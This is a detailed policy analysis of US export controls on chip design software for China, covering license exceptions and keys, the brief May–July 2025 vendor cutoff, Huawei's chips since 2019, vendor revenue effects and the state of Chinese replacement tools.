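The two design features that BIS singled out in December 2024 are closer to what Chinese accelerator designers need. Code 3D992.b covers software for multi-chip packages if the software handles complex 3D floorplans and runs advanced simulations of signal loss and electromagnetic interference. Huawei needs packaging tools for its Ascend accelerators. Code 3D993.b covers software designed or modified for chips made with multi-patterning, which SMIC's customers depend on. Exporters had to comply with both controls from December 31, 2024.

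Vendors can't remove multi-patterning as easily as gate-all-around support, since a router that can't divide shapes between masks is of little use at 7 nm. The code could cover a large part of their digital design tools. But BIS grouped it with equipment that also has legitimate uses at older nodes and that, in its view, did not justify a China-wide license requirement. BIS grouped packaging software with software for more sensitive equipment, which does face a China-wide requirement.

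### When a bug fix can go without a license

BIS also grants license exceptions, which let exporters skip the application in defined cases. The exception for bug fixes appears in *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It has four conditions:

- The update must do nothing except correct errors.
- The vendor must have exported the original software lawfully.
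- The update must go to the same recipient as the original.
- It must not add to what the software can do.

A patch that corrects an extraction tool's wrong formula for the capacitance between two wires qualifies for the exception. If the foundry changes its process and the tool needs a correction for an effect it has never modeled, that patch adds a function, so it probably doesn't qualify, although the customer may see both patches as repairs to the same calculation. Vendors' regular service releases often mix fixes with improvements, so to use the exception, a vendor would have to build and test a separate release that contains only the fixes.

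The second condition excludes users of pirated copies, and the third excludes a company that bought a used server with the software on it. A vendor also can't send the fix to a Chinese group's subsidiary that didn't receive the original software, even if another subsidiary did.

Most Chinese customers don't need the exception, because their vendors can send ordinary 3D991 software, including new features, without an export license. The exception matters only if the software needs a license and no stricter rule prevents the exception's use. Several stricter rules do. *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, another section of the eCFR, bars exporters from using it for a list of chipmaking equipment bound for China or for "associated software" in codes that include 3D992 and 3D993. A vendor could argue that packaging software isn't associated with any of that equipment, but this would be risky.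 The list doesn't include 3D006, the code for gate-all-around tools.

Exporters normally can't use license exceptions to supply companies on the Entity List. An older text of the regulations, which the online law library Chan Robles reproduces, allows only narrow exceptions, such as for the safety of civil aircraft in India and Pakistan. The advanced-node rule allows no license exceptions for design software.

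The table applies these rules to a pure bug fix for software that the vendor exported lawfully. If two rows fit a customer, the stricter one applies.

| Customer in China | Can the vendor send the fix without an export license? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designs 28 nm chips with ordinary tools | Yes | The software needs no license |
| Has an old gate-all-around tool and uses a foreign foundry | Yes | The bug-fix exception applies |
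| Uses restricted packaging or multi-patterning tools | Probably not | The general restrictions close the exception |
| Designs a 7 nm accelerator for SMIC | No, if the vendor knows | The advanced-node rule allows no exceptions |
| Huawei | No | It is on the Entity List |
| Any customer while the May 2025 letters were in force | No | The letters required a license |

The exception is therefore least useful to the companies that most concern US policymakers. It also gives nobody a lasting right to fixes, because BIS can suspend any license exception without notice.

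### License keys

Design software normally checks for a key, a small file that confirms the customer's right to run it. Since December 2, 2024, BIS has explicitly treated a key like the software it unlocks. If the vendor needs an export license to send the program, it also needs one to send the key, including a key that only renews an existing software license. This applies even if the customer already has the program and has used it lawfully.

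BIS called the change a clarification, which implies that exporters should already have been following it. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024) described it as an expansion, because the earlier text covered only information that unlocks encrypted items. The firm reads the new text to mean that a vendor exports the software again each time it supplies a key.

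The rule narrows the difference between losing updates and losing the software. Suppose all of a vendor's customers have three-year software licenses, each with one key for the whole term, and the start dates are spread evenly. If BIS suddenly requires an export license for all of them and grants none, the share of customers whose keys have run out is:

share expired = months since the cutoff ÷ 36

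A third of the customers would lose lawful use of their tools within a year, and two thirds within two years. A company with a ten-year software license, like those HiSilicon reportedly bought in 2019, could lawfully use its tools for much longer. But vendors often tie license keys to a particular server, so a customer who replaces a broken machine may need a new key.

When BIS approves an export of software, the approval also covers the keys for that software until the export license expires, but it doesn't cover upgrades. BIS can therefore let a customer keep running a program while refusing to approve newer versions, which leaves the customer with a frozen installation.

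BIS's new rule does not cover keys that unlock a dormant feature in a program the customer already uses. Older BIS policies cover these keys and vary by type of product.

### Advice and design files

An application engineer's explanation of how to get around a fault can count as technology, even when the vendor transfers no software. The regulations also cover transfers within a foreign country, so a vendor's employee in Shanghai may need an export license to give restricted information to a customer in the same city.

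The eCFR section with the bug-fix exception has a similar exception for technical help. It allows the minimum information a customer needs to install, operate, check or repair lawfully exported software, and training in those subjects. It doesn't allow technology for development or production. An engineer could probably use it to explain why a program won't start after a server upgrade. Advice on how tightly to pack the cells of a 7 nm accelerator goes beyond the exception because it helps to develop the chip. Deciding which help qualifies is a matter of judgment, and the stricter rules for listed companies and advanced nodes apply here too.

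A separate exception allows a vendor to send a customer another copy of a manual that BIS has already authorized, or a revised copy if the changes are purely editorial. A new chapter on a newly discovered bug would not count as an editorial change.

The regulations also cover some of the files that designers produce. If a Chinese company designs an accelerator above the US performance limits, and the design falls under US jurisdiction because of the US software or technology used to create it, the company needs an export license to send the design abroad for manufacture. BIS gives the example of a company in China that sends its design to a foundry in another country. The advanced-node rule covers accelerators made at SMIC. On paper, the United States had therefore already restricted software support for most serious Chinese accelerator projects before May 2025, except where the vendor didn't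 know what the customer was designing.

### The letters of May 2025

BIS removed that uncertainty with letters to the three big vendors. Cadence received its letter on May 23, 2025, and Synopsys on May 29. The letters required an export license for anything under 3D991 or 3E991 if a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. The vendors no longer had to know what a customer was designing. The letters also covered a foreign company's design office in Shanghai, because the requirement applied to parties located in China regardless of who owned them.

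BIS justified this by citing an unacceptable risk that the software would end up in military use. Kirkland & Ellis called it a novel use of such letters, which had typically named particular companies as the risk. The rules on military end uses allow almost no license exceptions, so the vendors couldn't use the exception for bug fixes. Because 3E991 was included, they also had to stop giving technical advice that fell under that code.

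The letters bound only the companies that received them, so other US suppliers of design software were free to continue. This gap was small because the three vendors dominate the Chinese market. Using letters to individual companies also made the measure easy to reverse, and BIS withdrew them on July 2, 2025, after just under six weeks. By the calculation above, only about 4% of three-year keys would have expired in that time, so the episode was mostly a test of what happens when customers lose updates and support.

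BIS could quickly do the same again, because a letter needs no public comment period. Under the advanced-node rule, it can give notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. When BIS gives notice under the military end-use rules, exporters must stop deliveries already in transit.

### The rules in December 2026

No general ban on design software for China has replaced the letters. The Entity List, the codes for particular features, the advanced-node rule and the treatment of keys all still apply. The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It mainly restricts data centers abroad that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and BIS's summary of the changes lists no new control on design software.

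The November rule affects Chinese designers who use outside foundries. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) introduced checks for foundries and packaging companies. These companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center accelerator unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this was for a foundry outside China to package the chip itself and confirm that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Xiaomi's 3 nm phone processor has 19 billion, which is below that limit.

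BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome this presumption for designers in countries where advanced AI chips need an export license, including China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorized, and the remaining options depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Chinese designer that loses its foundry this way has less use for new software releases for TSMC's nodes, so threatening to withdraw them gives the US less leverage.

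Another rule could soon cut off many more companies. Under the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, any company at least 50% owned by listed companies would automatically face the same restrictions as its owners, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explains in its notice suspending the rule. BIS adds up the shares of different owners, so a design company in which two listed firms hold 30% each would be covered. The rule also works through chains of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a chip designer:

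share of the designer held indirectly = 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%

The designer would still be covered, because the holding company is itself restricted and owns half of it.

BIS suspended the rule for one year from November 10, 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, so the rule is still suspended as of December 2026. Vendors can still supply an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company if no other control applies, but shared managers or projects are a warning sign. If the suspension lapses, vendors will need export licenses before sending such subsidiaries any more updates or keys.

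### Siemens and the allies

These rules apply to Siemens EDA even though its parent company is German. Software of US origin stays under US jurisdiction when a German office sends it to China, and Siemens EDA's Calibre software comes from Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company that Siemens bought in 2017.

Siemens could try to develop a replacement for Calibre in Germany, but recompiling the existing code there wouldn't be enough, because a foreign-made program generally falls under US rules for China if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. Siemens might not be free to sell Huawei even a program with little US code, because BIS also claims jurisdiction over some foreign products made with US technology or software. And foundries would have to approve the new checking program from scratch.

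US allies share only some of the US controls. The restriction on gate-all-around software came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, and the European Union also adopted it. BIS introduced the codes for packaging and multi-patterning software on its own. In September 2024, it had already created a separate series of codes, such as 3A901, for controls it shares with partner countries outside the Wassenaar process. The second digit after the letter in those codes is between 0 and 7, but in 3D991, 3D992 and 3D993 it is 9, so these three are not part of the series.

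This hardly affects the three big vendors, since US law covers their products anyway. It matters more for smaller suppliers in Europe and Japan. If their software contains little US content, they may be able to sell Chinese customers packaging tools and updates that a US vendor would need permission to supply.

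## What happened when updates were cut off: Huawei from 2019, all of China in 2025

The two best-documented cutoffs of chip design software are Huawei's, which began in May 2019 and continues today, and one that covered all of mainland China in 2025. Huawei later also lost its main foundry, so it is hard to tell how much harm the missing updates did. The companies affected in 2025 kept their foundries, but they got their updates back within six weeks.

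### Huawei loses updates but keeps TSMC

Huawei's addition to the Entity List took effect on May 16, 2019, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019). CDRinfo's *Huawei Loses Access to Chip Design Updates from Synopsys* reported, citing Nikkei, that Synopsys told its employees to suspend software updates for Huawei and put new sales of licensed circuit blocks on hold. At the time, only Synopsys and Cadence could supply what Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon, needed for its most advanced chips.

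The first chips released after the listing are weak evidence of the cutoff's effect, because HiSilicon had already done most of the work on them. Min reports in *EDA design company will stop providing updates to Hisilicon*, an article on a Huawei fan site, that HiSilicon had completed the designs of two phone processors, the Kirin 985 and 990. TSMC made both on 7 nm processes. Huawei had presented its first large AI accelerator, the Ascend 910, in October 2018, seven months before the listing.

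Huawei launched the Kirin 9000, a phone processor made on TSMC's new 5 nm process, in October 2020, 17 months after losing its updates. The chip suggests that a large, experienced team can finish a design with 15 billion transistors without bug fixes or vendor support, assuming that Huawei really received neither. It doesn't show that old tools can handle a node that came after them, because TSMC had announced a complete set of design tools and files for 5 nm in April 2019, about six weeks before the listing, and Huawei, as one of TSMC's largest customers, was probably already using them.

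In May 2020, the Commerce Department (2020) complained that Huawei was still designing chips with US software and having foreign foundries make them with US equipment. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said Huawei was trying to replace American technology but still depended on it. BIS then required foundries to get a US license before using US technology to make chips Huawei had designed. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last deliveries in mid-September. In August, the Commerce Department (2020) tightened the rule for other foreign products made with US technology and added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List.

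For about 16 months, Huawei was without its software vendors but still had its foundry, TSMC. It launched a 5 nm chip at about the same time as Apple, TSMC's biggest customer, so the software controls had not yet caused a visible delay.

### Seven years of chips

Huawei launched its next flagship phone processor after the Kirin 9000, the Kirin 9000S, 34 months later, in the Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023. SMIC made the chip on N+2, a 7 nm-class process. The table shows the number of months from May 2019 to each launch, but engineers finish a design long before the chip goes on sale.

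| Chip | Launch | Months since the listing | Process | Public evidence about the design tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 990 | September 2019 | 4 | TSMC 7 nm | HiSilicon finished the design before the listing |
| Kirin 9000 | October 2020 | 17 | TSMC 5 nm | US tools; certified versions existed before the listing |
| Kirin 9000S | August 2023 | 51 | SMIC N+2 (7 nm-class) | US tools, versions unknown |
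| Kirin 9020 | November 2024 | 66 | SMIC N+2 (7 nm-class) | Imported tools, versions unknown |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | November 2025 | 78 | SMIC N+3 (7 or 6 nm-class) | No details |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | More than 80 | No new process, but two stacked layers | Huawei has preliminary tools of its own for stacking |

The accelerators followed a similar path. Huawei moved its Ascend line to SMIC's 7 nm-class process with the Ascend 910B, and the Ascend 910C combines two dies in one package. Huawei scheduled the next model, the Ascend 950, for 2026 but didn't say which process it would use. The accelerators are harder to interpret than the phone chips because TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in an Ascend 910B in 2024, which means Huawei's loss of TSMC was less complete than the rules required.

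To move its chips to SMIC, HiSilicon had to use its design software to place and route them again with SMIC's cells, calculate the wires' resistance and capacitance from SMIC's data, and pass SMIC's layout checks. The process design kit for N+2 almost certainly came out after May 2019. If HiSilicon did this work with software from 2019, the Kirin 9000S is strong evidence that design software can stay useful for four years without updates, at least when the foundry writes its kit for old tools. If HiSilicon had newer software, the chip is evidence that software got through the controls.

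### Where Huawei's tools came from

A teardown can reveal the process used to make a chip, but not which version of the routing software laid out its wires. Outsiders must therefore infer from other evidence how HiSilicon managed without authorized updates.

Huawei may have relied on old licenses. The former employee who spoke to DIGITIMES Asia described ten-year licenses bought in 2019 for tools that supported 7 nm, which would cover every chip in the table. But Richardson and Aarne found one source that put Huawei's usual contract length at one year and another that put typical licenses at three. Even a three-year license signed just before the listing would have expired in May 2022, 15 months before the Kirin 9000S went on sale. Richardson and Aarne also mention a rumor that Huawei signed a multi-year contract shortly before the controls of October 2022. That date makes little sense for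 a direct purchase, because US vendors had needed an export license to supply Huawei since May 2019.

HiSilicon may also have received newer software through other companies. Richardson and Aarne consider this the most likely explanation, but they offer no direct proof that Huawei designed its 7 nm chip this way. Listing a customer doesn't always stop deliveries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Cadence admitted that it had unlawfully supplied a different listed Chinese institution until September 2020.

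Chinese tools are the least likely explanation for the 2023 chip. According to Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025), the tools that Huawei developed with domestic companies date from March 2023, five months before the Kirin 9000S went on sale, and were for chips at 14 nm and above. HiSilicon must have finished the Kirin's layout well before then. Stewart Randall stated in TechNode in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips, its Kirin phone chips and the Siyuan accelerators from the Chinese company Cambricon still relied on imported design tools. Some Chinese vendors claimed to support 7 nm or even 5 nm, but according to Randall they covered only part of the design process. The Chinese tools that had passed customers' trials were mainly for analog chips and older nodes. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware, however, considered Chinese tools good enough for 7 nm and older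 processes. Both accounts could be right if Chinese tools handled some steps at 7 nm and imported ones did the rest.

Randall doesn't say how old Huawei's imported copies were, but HiSilicon most likely used a changing mix of tools. It could have done most of the work on the 7 nm-class chips with old licenses, because the vendors had supported multi-patterning and FinFETs for years by 2019. For large packages and stacked dies, it probably needed newer imports, its own programs or both.

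Huawei would have launched much the same chips whether its software dated from 2019 or from last year, because SMIC couldn't make chips with gate-all-around transistors or backside power. The absence of those features from Huawei's chips therefore doesn't support the old-license explanation.

### Lost software or lost factories

Many analysts have treated Huawei's decline after 2019 as proof that controls on design software work. Richardson and Aarne cite Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who said that the restrictions on ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 were so successful that they inspired the controls of 2022. But Richardson and Aarne point out that every US restriction on design software up to that time had come with restrictions on hardware, and they argue that analysts credited the software controls with damage the hardware controls had done.

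Some of their evidence is weak. They write that SMIC stopped making 14 nm chips within a year of October 2022 because it lacked American equipment, but in 2023 SMIC was making a more advanced 7 nm-class chip for Huawei. They also describe the loss of TSMC as part of the 2019 ban, although TSMC kept supplying Huawei until September 2020. Correcting this date strengthens their argument, because Huawei launched a 5 nm processor after the software controls had been in force for 17 months, and it stopped releasing new flagship processors only after it lost TSMC.

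A comparison with Apple gives a rough way to separate the two causes. In the fall of 2020, both companies launched phone processors made on TSMC's 5 nm process. In the fall of 2023, Apple's newest processor used TSMC's 3 nm process, while Huawei's used SMIC's 7 nm-class one:

| | Huawei | Apple | Huawei's lag in nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2020 | 5 nm | 5 nm | 0 |
| Fall 2023 | 7 nm-class | 3 nm | 2 |

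Missing software can't explain why Huawei went back from 5 to 7 nm, because HiSilicon had already completed a 5 nm design. It might have kept Huawei from moving from 5 to 3 nm, but no foundry capable of making 3 nm chips was allowed to work for the company. Losing manufacturing was therefore enough to cause the whole two-node gap. This comparison considers only the node, however. Old tools may also have made Huawei's chips later, larger or slower, and nobody outside the company can measure that.

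Richardson and Aarne are probably right about what caused the damage, but Huawei's experience doesn't show that a company with access to TSMC could do without updates. TSMC's 3 nm process went into volume production at the end of 2022. Huawei would have needed certified 3 nm tools by about 2021 to be among the first customers, and its licensed tools from 2019 would have lacked important features, such as placement of cells with mixed heights. So the loss of updates should have started to hurt Huawei badly in 2021, but by then it had already lost access to TSMC.

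Russia's case doesn't settle the matter either, because its chip designers lost their software vendors and TSMC at about the same time in 2022. A better test would be a company that lost its updates but kept its foundry, and in May 2025 hundreds of Chinese companies were in that position.

### From May 23 to July 2, 2025

Synopsys received its letter from BIS six days after Cadence and Siemens received theirs, just after it had published its quarterly results. Synopsys (2025) suspended its financial forecasts the day the letter arrived. The cutoff therefore lasted 40 days for Cadence's customers and 34 for Synopsys's.

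A source at a Chinese design company told Caixin that on May 29 the company could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre checking program, but that Synopsys's software was still available. The next day, Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders, according to an internal letter that Reuters saw (Taipei Times, 2025). It also closed its support portal, SolvNetPlus, to Chinese customers.

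In mid-June, Synopsys resumed sales of some hardware and licensed circuit blocks and reopened the portal, but restricted access to certain documents about design software, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), which cited Reuters. Sales of its main design tools remained suspended, and it couldn't take on new customers. The company had probably concluded that some of its products fell outside the two export codes in the letter. It had described its first interpretation of the rules as preliminary.

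During these weeks, a team partway through a layout could keep routing and checking it with installed software, as long as the team already had the files it needed and didn't run into a fault that required the vendor's help.

The restrictions also ended suddenly. Siemens said in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) that it had restored full access to its software and resumed sales and support by July 3. Cadence and Synopsys (2025) said they were restoring access. Ning (2025), in *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs*, reported that BIS had lifted the restrictions only for processes at 28 nm and above. That limit is probably a reporting error, because the original letters had no such threshold, and TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice* (2025) quotes a Cadence filing that says BIS had rescinded the letter's license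 requirements, with no mention of a node.

The timing had more to do with trade talks than with chip design. Kirkland & Ellis linked the letters to US negotiations with China over rare earth minerals and suggested that the government might retract them if tensions between the two countries eased. China also had leverage over the software vendors. Its antitrust regulator was holding up Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys while the restrictions were in place, according to TrendForce, citing the Financial Times. The purchase closed on July 17, about two weeks after BIS withdrew the restrictions.

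### Updates stopped at once, not when contracts ended

Accounts from the time disagree about when customers lost their updates. Randall wrote in TechNode that maintenance and updates would stop once contracts ended, and TrendForce relayed a similar account from the Chinese site Mydrivers. But Kirkland & Ellis advised that the letters already prohibited updates.

The vendors' own records support the lawyers. Siemens could "resume" support in July only if it had stopped providing it. In its internal letter, Synopsys halted services as well as new sales from May 29. John Wall, Cadence's chief financial officer, said in *CDNS Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company had to pause recording much of the Chinese revenue it normally counts gradually over the life of a contract. Cadence also removed the affected orders from its backlog, the total value of work ordered but not yet delivered. It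 would have had no reason to do this if the restrictions had applied only to new contracts.

Randall and Mydrivers were probably describing the right to use the software, which did last until the contract or the license key ran out. The keys may have been the tighter limit. According to Mydrivers, Synopsys issues a new key for each year of a contract. BIS treats a key like the program it unlocks, so customers whose keys came up for renewal during the cutoff couldn't count on getting new ones. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, the share of Synopsys's customers in this position was:

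34 ÷ 365 = 9%

That is more than twice the 4% in the earlier estimate, which assumed three-year keys. If the ban had lasted a year, every customer with an annual key would have lost lawful use of its tools, even if its contract had two years left.

### What the vendors lost

Cadence's revenue from China dipped during the cutoff and then rose sharply. The company said that China contributed 11% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 9% in the second, or about $137 million and $115 million based on the totals in TradingView's *CADENCE DESIGN SYSTEMS INC SEC 10-Q Report* (2025), a summary of the company's second-quarter filing. In the third quarter, China contributed $245 million, or 18%, according to TradingView's *CADENCE DESIGN SYSTEMS INC SEC 10-Q Report* (2025) for that quarter.

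| | Before the cutoff | Quarter with most of the cutoff | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence's revenue in China | About $137 million (January to March) | About $115 million (April to June) | $245 million (July to September) |
| Synopsys's revenue in China | Down 29% on the year before (February to April) | Up on the previous quarter (May to July) | Down 18% for the year to October |

The dip at Cadence was smaller than a complete stop would have caused. The letters were in force for 39 of the quarter's 91 days. If Chinese revenue had continued at the first quarter's rate until May 22 and then fallen to zero, it would have been:

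137 × 52 ÷ 91 = $78 million

Cadence probably made up some of the difference by delivering hardware and other products whose revenue it records immediately, either before the cutoff or, if the letters didn't cover them, after it.

The jump in the third quarter suggests that most of the missing revenue was only delayed. Cadence averaged $180 million per quarter in China over the second and third quarters, compared with $137 million before the cutoff. Some of this was paused revenue that it could now count. *Cadence Q3 2025* (expansestocks, 2025), a post on an investor's blog, attributes about $150 million of the growth in Cadence's backlog in the third quarter to delayed Chinese business. Some customers may also have bought more than they needed in case the restrictions came back, but Cadence's figures don't show this separately. In July, Wall raised the forecast for Chinese revenue in 2025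 from flat to slight growth.

Synopsys had a worse year in China, but the cutoff can't have caused most of the decline, which was steeper before it than over the year as a whole. Revenue from China was already down 29% in the last quarter Synopsys reported before BIS's letter, according to Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs* (2025). Synopsys (2025) told investors that this revenue rose from the previous three months in the May to July quarter, which included all 34 days of the cutoff, though two weeks of sales by Ansys may have contributed. For the full year, it fell 18%, or 22% without Ansys, according to MarketBeat's *Synopsys Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2025). Chief executive Sassine Ghazi blamed the "cumulative impact of restrictions" and compared the market with 2020 and 2021, when Chinese start-ups were spending heavily.

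### Which projects suffered

The Chinese companies most at risk were those that depended on TSMC's newest processes. Besides Xiaomi, Tom's Hardware named Lenovo, which makes computers, and Bitmain, which designs cryptocurrency-mining chips. Two other Chinese firms, Brite Semiconductor and VeriSilicon, had said publicly that they used Synopsys and Cadence software. The vendors haven't named any chip that came out late because of the cutoff, and customers have good reasons to keep such delays secret.

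Synopsys did tell investors that the restrictions had disrupted the start of new chip designs in China and that expected sales of licensed circuit blocks had fallen through as a result. According to DIGITIMES, six weeks of restrictions were enough to make customers hesitate over long-term investments. This is plausible, because a new project needs more from its suppliers than one already under way. The team has to license circuit blocks and commit to tools for years, and a manager who doubts that the vendor can keep delivering will put off signing.

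But Synopsys was explaining a disappointing quarter, and it also blamed problems at a large foundry customer and its own decisions about which products to develop. Cadence faced the same restrictions for six days longer, yet its worldwide revenue from circuit blocks grew more than 25% in the second quarter. The cutoff probably delayed some Chinese projects, but Synopsys's results don't show how many.

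Technical decay would have been almost invisible in such a short time. In the middle case of the earlier estimate for bug fixes, a two-year project runs into four bugs that hold up the whole schedule. Over 40 days, the expected number is:

4 × 40 ÷ 730 = 0.22

If such bugs occur at random, about 80% of projects would have had none during the cutoff. New design kits would have caused little trouble either. If foundries released kits at the pace SkyWater later did, one every 231 days, about one project in six would have received a new kit during the cutoff, and many kits don't need new software. Even if foundries revised their kits every month, a team could usually have waited a few weeks before switching. Teams that avoid upgrading in the middle of a project wouldn't have installed an update that summer anyway.

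The absence of reported failures in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that customers can manage without updates. Even if tools without updates became useless after two years, the first 40 days would have looked much the same. The episode is better evidence of how quickly the controls can take effect, since within about a week of the first letters the three vendors had stopped downloads, support or both for customers throughout China. The cutoff also gave those customers a reason to prepare for another, by buying more from the US vendors while they could or by trying Chinese tools. The Wire China reported that the ban, though short, had benefited Chinese software developers.

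## What can replace the vendors' updates

A company that loses its updates can keep its old US software and look elsewhere for fixes, advice and new features, or it can switch to a Chinese tool whose vendor supplies them. Few companies would have to make this choice for the whole design at once, because design tools exchange files in mostly standard formats. For example, a team can keep an old US router and use a new Chinese extraction tool after it.

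The table compares the two approaches. The entries are judgments based on how the tools work.

| What the company lost | If it keeps the old US tool | If it switches to a Chinese tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | Its own engineers or AI agents find workarounds | The vendor fixes bugs, but a young tool has more of them |
| Engineers' help | Former vendor employees, in-house teams and AI agents | The vendor's engineers, who have seen fewer finished chips |
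| Releases matched to a node | Works only if the foundry writes its kit for the old version | Works if the foundry shares its process data early |
| New features | Scripts and in-house programs | Available at some steps, especially for stacked chips |

Suppliers in other countries fill some gaps too. Reinsch and Junusova cite a 2023 report that Chinese companies used design software from 63 firms. Of these, 37 were Chinese and 14 American, and most of the others were small specialists such as Germany's MunEDA and Japan's Zuken. None of these specialists sells a complete set of tools for a large digital chip, so a designer of AI accelerators who wants to replace the big three has to rely mostly on Chinese vendors.

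### Chinese tools along the design flow

Randall wrote in TechNode that China had at least 60 design software companies in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and that they covered nearly all types of tool. Reinsch and Junusova cite a lower coverage figure, about 70% of tool types, from a 2023 industry report, and say that the companies had not yet formed a complete toolchain. In both figures, a type counts as covered if a product exists, however well it works.

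Replacement tools cover analog design best. *瞄准布局布线环节 国产EDA龙头华大九天1.49亿元参股芯行纪* (陈, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, lists full Empyrean design flows for analog, memory and radio-frequency circuits and for flat-panel displays, but only a set of tools for digital circuits. Empyrean's range is therefore weakest in digital design, which designers of AI accelerators need most because their chips are mostly digital.

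Other companies cover some of the digital steps. Phlexing, based in Hangzhou, sells GloryEX for extraction and GloryBolt for power analysis. Empyrean has Argus, a layout checking platform for stacked chips, which *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) described in June as a recent launch. Xpeedic's 2027 release, announced in October, adds a process design kit for stacked chips and joint simulation of optical and electronic circuits (界面, *芯和半导体发布EDA2027版本，AI for EDA走向平台化*, 2026).

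| Design step | Chinese product or company | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checking | HimaFormal MC | On show with an AI agent in July |
| Synthesis | Easy-Logic, for logic optimization | Empyrean plans to buy control |
| Placement and routing | AmazeSys | Validated by Chinese chip designers, but behind foreign tools, according to Empyrean |
| Extraction | GloryEX | Tested with other Chinese tools on a real chip project |
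| Timing signoff | None named in reports on Huawei's toolchain | PrimeTime does over 90% of this work worldwide |
| Power analysis | GloryBolt | Tested in the same project as GloryEX |
| Layout checks | Argus | Has a platform for stacked chips, but most Chinese designers use Calibre |
| Stacked chips and packages | Xpeedic | New process kit in the 2027 release |

Chinese vendors may find it easiest to win customers in packaging and stacking. US vendors need export licenses to sell China their more advanced packaging software, and their tools weren't built to split a circuit between stacked layers gate by gate, as Huawei's Tau proposal requires. Chinese vendors therefore have less catching up to do there than in routing or timing, where Synopsys and Cadence have decades of experience.

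### Supporting a step at 7 nm and designing a chip at 7 nm

Empyrean says its tools support designs down to 7 nm, according to Reinsch and Junusova. A circuit simulator supports 7 nm once it has the right equations for FinFETs and can read a foundry's 7 nm transistor models. An engineer could then use it to design a memory cell. A team designing a whole accelerator also needs synthesis, routing, extraction, timing, power and layout tools that work with the same 7 nm design kit. Randall noted that vendors that claimed to support 7 or even 5 nm covered only part of this process.

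The position therefore depends heavily on the node:

- **28 nm and above:** Chinese analog tools have passed customers' trials, and some digital tools work too.
- **14 nm:** Huawei said in 2023 that the tools it had developed with Chinese partners could design chips at this node and above.
- **7 nm:** Chinese products exist for several steps, but no company has publicly shown a chip that it took through the whole flow with Chinese tools alone.
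- **5 and 3 nm:** Reinsch and Junusova wrote in 2025 that Chinese tools were still far from replacing the full range of US ones.

The gap at 3 nm and below will be especially hard to close. SMIC has no process at these nodes on which Chinese vendors could test their tools, and TSMC has little reason to share unfinished process data with a Chinese start-up when Synopsys and Cadence already supply its customers.

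Company statements are also weaker evidence than finished chips. A vendor can announce support for a node after running a few test circuits. A customer trial that compares the tool with a US tool on an old design is better evidence, though the customer risks nothing. A tape-out means somebody trusted the tool enough to pay for masks, and working chips show that the trust was justified. For the digital tools in the table, the public evidence mostly goes no further than customer trials and a test on one project.

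### What Empyrean bought in 2026

In the fall of 2026, Empyrean stepped up its efforts to fill the gaps in its digital tools by investing in other companies. On September 30 it agreed to pay about 149 million yuan ($22 million) for 6.90% of 芯行纪 (Xinxingji), which makes the placement and routing tool AmazeSys. Empyrean said in its stock exchange filing that China, which once had no routing tools of its own, now had some, but that they were still behind the international level. It described AmazeSys as functionally complete and said well-known Chinese chip designers had validated it. According to 陈's account of the filing, Empyrean didn't name the designers or a process node.

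A stake of 6.90% doesn't give Empyrean control of the company or its source code. Empyrean already owned 7.13% of another router developer, 亿方联创 (Yifang Lianchuang), which it had invested in three years earlier, and it says the two investments will complement each other. Customers would benefit most if Empyrean's tools and one of these routers used the same timing calculations. When a router and a signoff tool calculate delays differently, the router may leave a path that later fails the timing check, and the team has to repair it.

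Empyrean's other deal goes further. It plans to buy a controlling stake in Easy-Logic for about 219 million yuan ($32.9 million), as Li (2026), in *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps with US$32.9 million Easy-Logic acquisition*, reported in November. Easy-Logic specializes in logic optimization, the part of synthesis that looks for a smaller or faster circuit with the same function. A simple case is:

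(a AND b) OR (a AND c) = a AND (b OR c)

The left side needs three gates and the right side needs two. An accelerator repeats its multiplier thousands of times, so removing one gate from the multiplier removes thousands from the chip. Empyrean's recent deals also target a gap in verification, according to Li (2026), in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*.

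The two purchases cost about $55 million in total, compared with the $35 billion Synopsys paid for Ansys. Empyrean also spent about 411 million yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, or 73% of its revenue, and lost 45 million yuan. At that pace, and at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, it spends about $123 million a year on research and development, a twentieth of what Synopsys spent in its 2025 financial year. Empyrean's research and development team of 1,128 people is large by Chinese standards but small for a company that wants to cover every step of chip design.

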